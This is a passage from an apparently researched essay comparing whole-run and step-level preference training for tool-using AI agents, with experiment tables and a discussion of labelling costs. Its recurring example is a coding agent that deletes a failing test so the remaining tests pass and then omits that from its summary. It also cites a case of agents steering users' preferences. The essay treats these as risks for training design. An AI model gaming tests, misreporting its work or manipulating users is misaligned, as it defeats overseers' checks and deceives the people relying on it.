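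The coding agent's two runs have the same first two steps, so the terms for those steps cancel in the whole-run loss. That loss makes the agent less likely to delete the test, but also less likely to rerun the tests afterwards, which was a sensible step. The step-level loss affects only the choice at step 3. If the runs had begun differently, the whole-run loss would also have made the losing run's first two steps less likely, even though nothing was wrong with them.

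The term "step-level" can be misleading. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a loss that compares two runs from the point where they split to the end of each. Because the shared steps before the split cancel, this is exactly the whole-run loss, applied to two runs that start the same way. Credit assignment is therefore still a problem for every step after the split.

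Comparing two single steps doesn't fully solve credit assignment, because a tool call can be dozens of tokens long and only one of them may be wrong. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that limits how far the model can drift from a frozen copy of itself at each token.

### Experiments with agents that use tools

Gao and colleagues tested agents on household chores in a text-based simulation, shopping on a simulated website and querying databases. The agents first learned to imitate runs by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and then trained on preferences between those runs and their own. The table shows average scores out of 100 for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

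| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Pairs of whole runs | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Pairs of continuations with a shared beginning | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Gao and colleagues' combined method | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Comparing whole runs worked about as well as comparing continuations, perhaps partly because both losses spread credit over many steps. The combined method uses both kinds of comparison and adds pairs of intermediate length. To make these pairs, GPT-4o divides each expert run into sub-tasks, such as finding an object, and the agent writes its own sequence of the same length for each one. Both sequences in a pair start from the same state, as in Frye and Feige's longer clips.

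Removing the sub-task pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other kinds. But the combined method also trained on easier pairs before harder ones, and without this schedule the larger model's score fell by 2.5 points. It also used more kinds of data than the methods it was compared with, so the experiment doesn't show how well sub-task pairs would work on their own.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looked for the individual steps that made a run fail. Their agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, searches the web, reads files and runs tools. The method has four stages:

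1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the system keeps only the failed runs.
2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives.
3. Claude also scores the original step and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The system keeps a step if the original scored below 0.45 and an alternative scored above 0.65.
4. The system replaces the original step with a high-scoring alternative and lets the small agent finish the task. If it succeeds, the alternative and the original become a preference pair.

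The table shows the percentage of questions that the agent answered correctly on two benchmarks, GAIA (103 questions) and XBench-DeepSearch (100 questions).

| Training | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.9 | 23 |
| Successful expert runs over the agent's failed runs | 38.9 | 22 |
| Pairs at every step, based on Claude's scores | 38.9 | 25 |
| Steps from successful runs over steps from failed runs | 44.6 | 24 |
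| Li and colleagues' method | 49.5 | 29 |

Step-level pairs based only on another model's scores were no better than whole runs on GAIA, so comparing smaller units doesn't help much if the labels are unreliable. Li and colleagues' agent scored 43.6 with 4,126 pairs when they skipped the check in stage 4, and 49.5 with 671 pairs when they included it. When they kept the check but skipped Claude's scoring, the agent scored 48.5 with 1,967 pairs, so the scoring mainly reduced the number of pairs.

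Training on whole-run pairs also worked badly over repeated rounds. On the easiest GAIA questions, the agent improved at first, but by the third round it was worse than after imitation alone. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to the penalty on good steps in failed runs, which made the agent unlearn correct behaviour. Their method reached 61.5 per cent on these questions by the second round and stayed there in the third.

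Li and colleagues' method beats the next best one by about five questions on GAIA. Some of the gain also comes from learning what a stronger model would do. The small agent scored 42.7 when it generated the better steps itself instead of getting them from Claude.

The check in stage 4 can also be wrong by chance. Suppose the agent has a 20 per cent chance of finishing the task from some point, whatever it does next. If the system tries five alternatives there, at least one succeeds 67 per cent of the time, and the system then records the agent's original step in the training data as a mistake, even though it made no difference.

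### People, other models or repeated attempts

In both of these agent experiments, a program or another model judged the outcomes, and the preferences between steps or runs came from those judgements, not from people. The results therefore show how well a policy can learn from each format, but not how well people can compare steps or runs.

Human labels are expensive, so designers have turned to automatic ones, often using another language model as the judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B to label the steps of agents that look up information before answering a question. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84 per cent of the model's labels. When Li and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 as the judge, success on the easiest GAIA questions fell from 61.5 to 53.3 per cent, even though the system still checked the outcomes. A model's judgement may be the only practical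 option when successful runs are rare, as in *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025), where agents work with images as well as text.

A designer can also estimate how good a step is by letting the agent continue from it several times. *Math-Shepherd*, a 2023 method that *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, labels steps of mathematical solutions according to how many of these continuations reach the correct answer. With $M$ continuations that end in rewards $R_1, \dots, R_M$, the estimate is

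$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_j$$

This does the same job as the simulated runs in preference-based approximate policy iteration.

Labels based on few continuations are noisy. If one step leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, five continuations from each will rank the better step higher in 63 per cent of cases, tie the two in 20 per cent, and rank the worse step higher in 17 per cent. Continuing five times from every step of a 20-step run takes about as much computing as 50 complete runs. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the value of whole sub-tasks, so that each decision gets more continuations from the same total.

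Li and colleagues limit token use by testing only steps that look promising. Not counting the runs that every method needs, their labels took about 168 million tokens per round of training, compared with 141 million for scoring every step with a model and 212 million for collecting expert runs for whole-run pairs. Whole-run labels take few extra tokens if the system already has good and bad runs to pair, but not if it needs a stronger model to produce the good ones.

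Estimates from continuations also depend on the current agent's ability, so a good step may get a low estimate because the agent can't yet follow it up well. The estimates can also be wrong if the test of success is flawed. If the coding agent deletes the failing test, every continuation passes the remaining tests, so the deletion gets a perfect score.

A person who judges the deletion itself can reject it. Uesato and colleagues give a related reason for using process supervision. An agent that learns from users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the agent to cause such changes. However, the person judging has to understand each step. Someone can measure a chip's power consumption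 and area without knowing why its layout works, but judging the design decisions takes an expert.

Programs can check some properties of a step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each operation against its declared type, meaning the kind of input it accepts and the kind of output it returns. Such a check could reject a command that passes a date where the tool requires a price, but it can't determine whether running the command was a good idea.

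### Feedback on long runs

These experiments used fairly short runs. Nearly all of *PRO-Step*'s pairs come from the first three steps, and Li and colleagues' runs averaged 1,381 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Agents can now take on far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates estimates from METR, an evaluation organisation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent runs or how long its work takes to review. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, and the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

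The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could change the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for an estimate of 24 hours, for example, could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation.

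Suppose a run on a long task has 400 steps and the trainer needs 15 seconds to read each one. Reading two runs takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and produces one comparison. In the same time, Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have made about 3,000 comparisons of short clips.

Comparing only the results is much faster, and it may be enough if the trainer can test them thoroughly. But it teaches the agent nothing about the steps it took, and the trainer can miss that the agent deleted a test. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) recommends comparing whole runs where rewards for single steps are hard to define, but notes that this gives only coarse guidance for tasks with many steps.

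Single steps are short but hard to judge out of context. To compare two options at step 300, the trainer needs to know what happened in the previous 299 steps, which would take about 75 minutes to read. Both options share this history, so the trainer reads it only once and can also use it to judge other decisions in the same run. Asking for several judgements about one run is therefore more efficient than asking for one judgement about each of several runs, although the agent then gets feedback on fewer kinds of task.

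People can find it hard to judge steps even in short runs. Uesato and colleagues had raters look for the first mistake in training solutions to problems the model usually got wrong, and the raters agreed 92 per cent of the time. When the final answer was right, they agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether the whole solution was correct. Most of these solutions had no mistakes, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement as Fleiss' kappa does, was only 0.34. These solutions were about six lines long, and the raters had a reference solution. A subtle fault in a successful 400-step run is probably much harder to find.

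Other models can read long logs quickly, but their judgement may be weakest where people most need help giving feedback, on tasks whose results a program can't check. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

As a compromise, the trainer could compare two attempts at one sub-task that start from the same point, as in Gao and colleagues' method. If the 400 steps form 20 sub-tasks, reading two attempts at one takes 10 minutes. The trainer would also need a summary of the earlier work. If the agent writes that summary, it can leave out the deleted test, so the trainer or a separate program would have to check the summary against the log.
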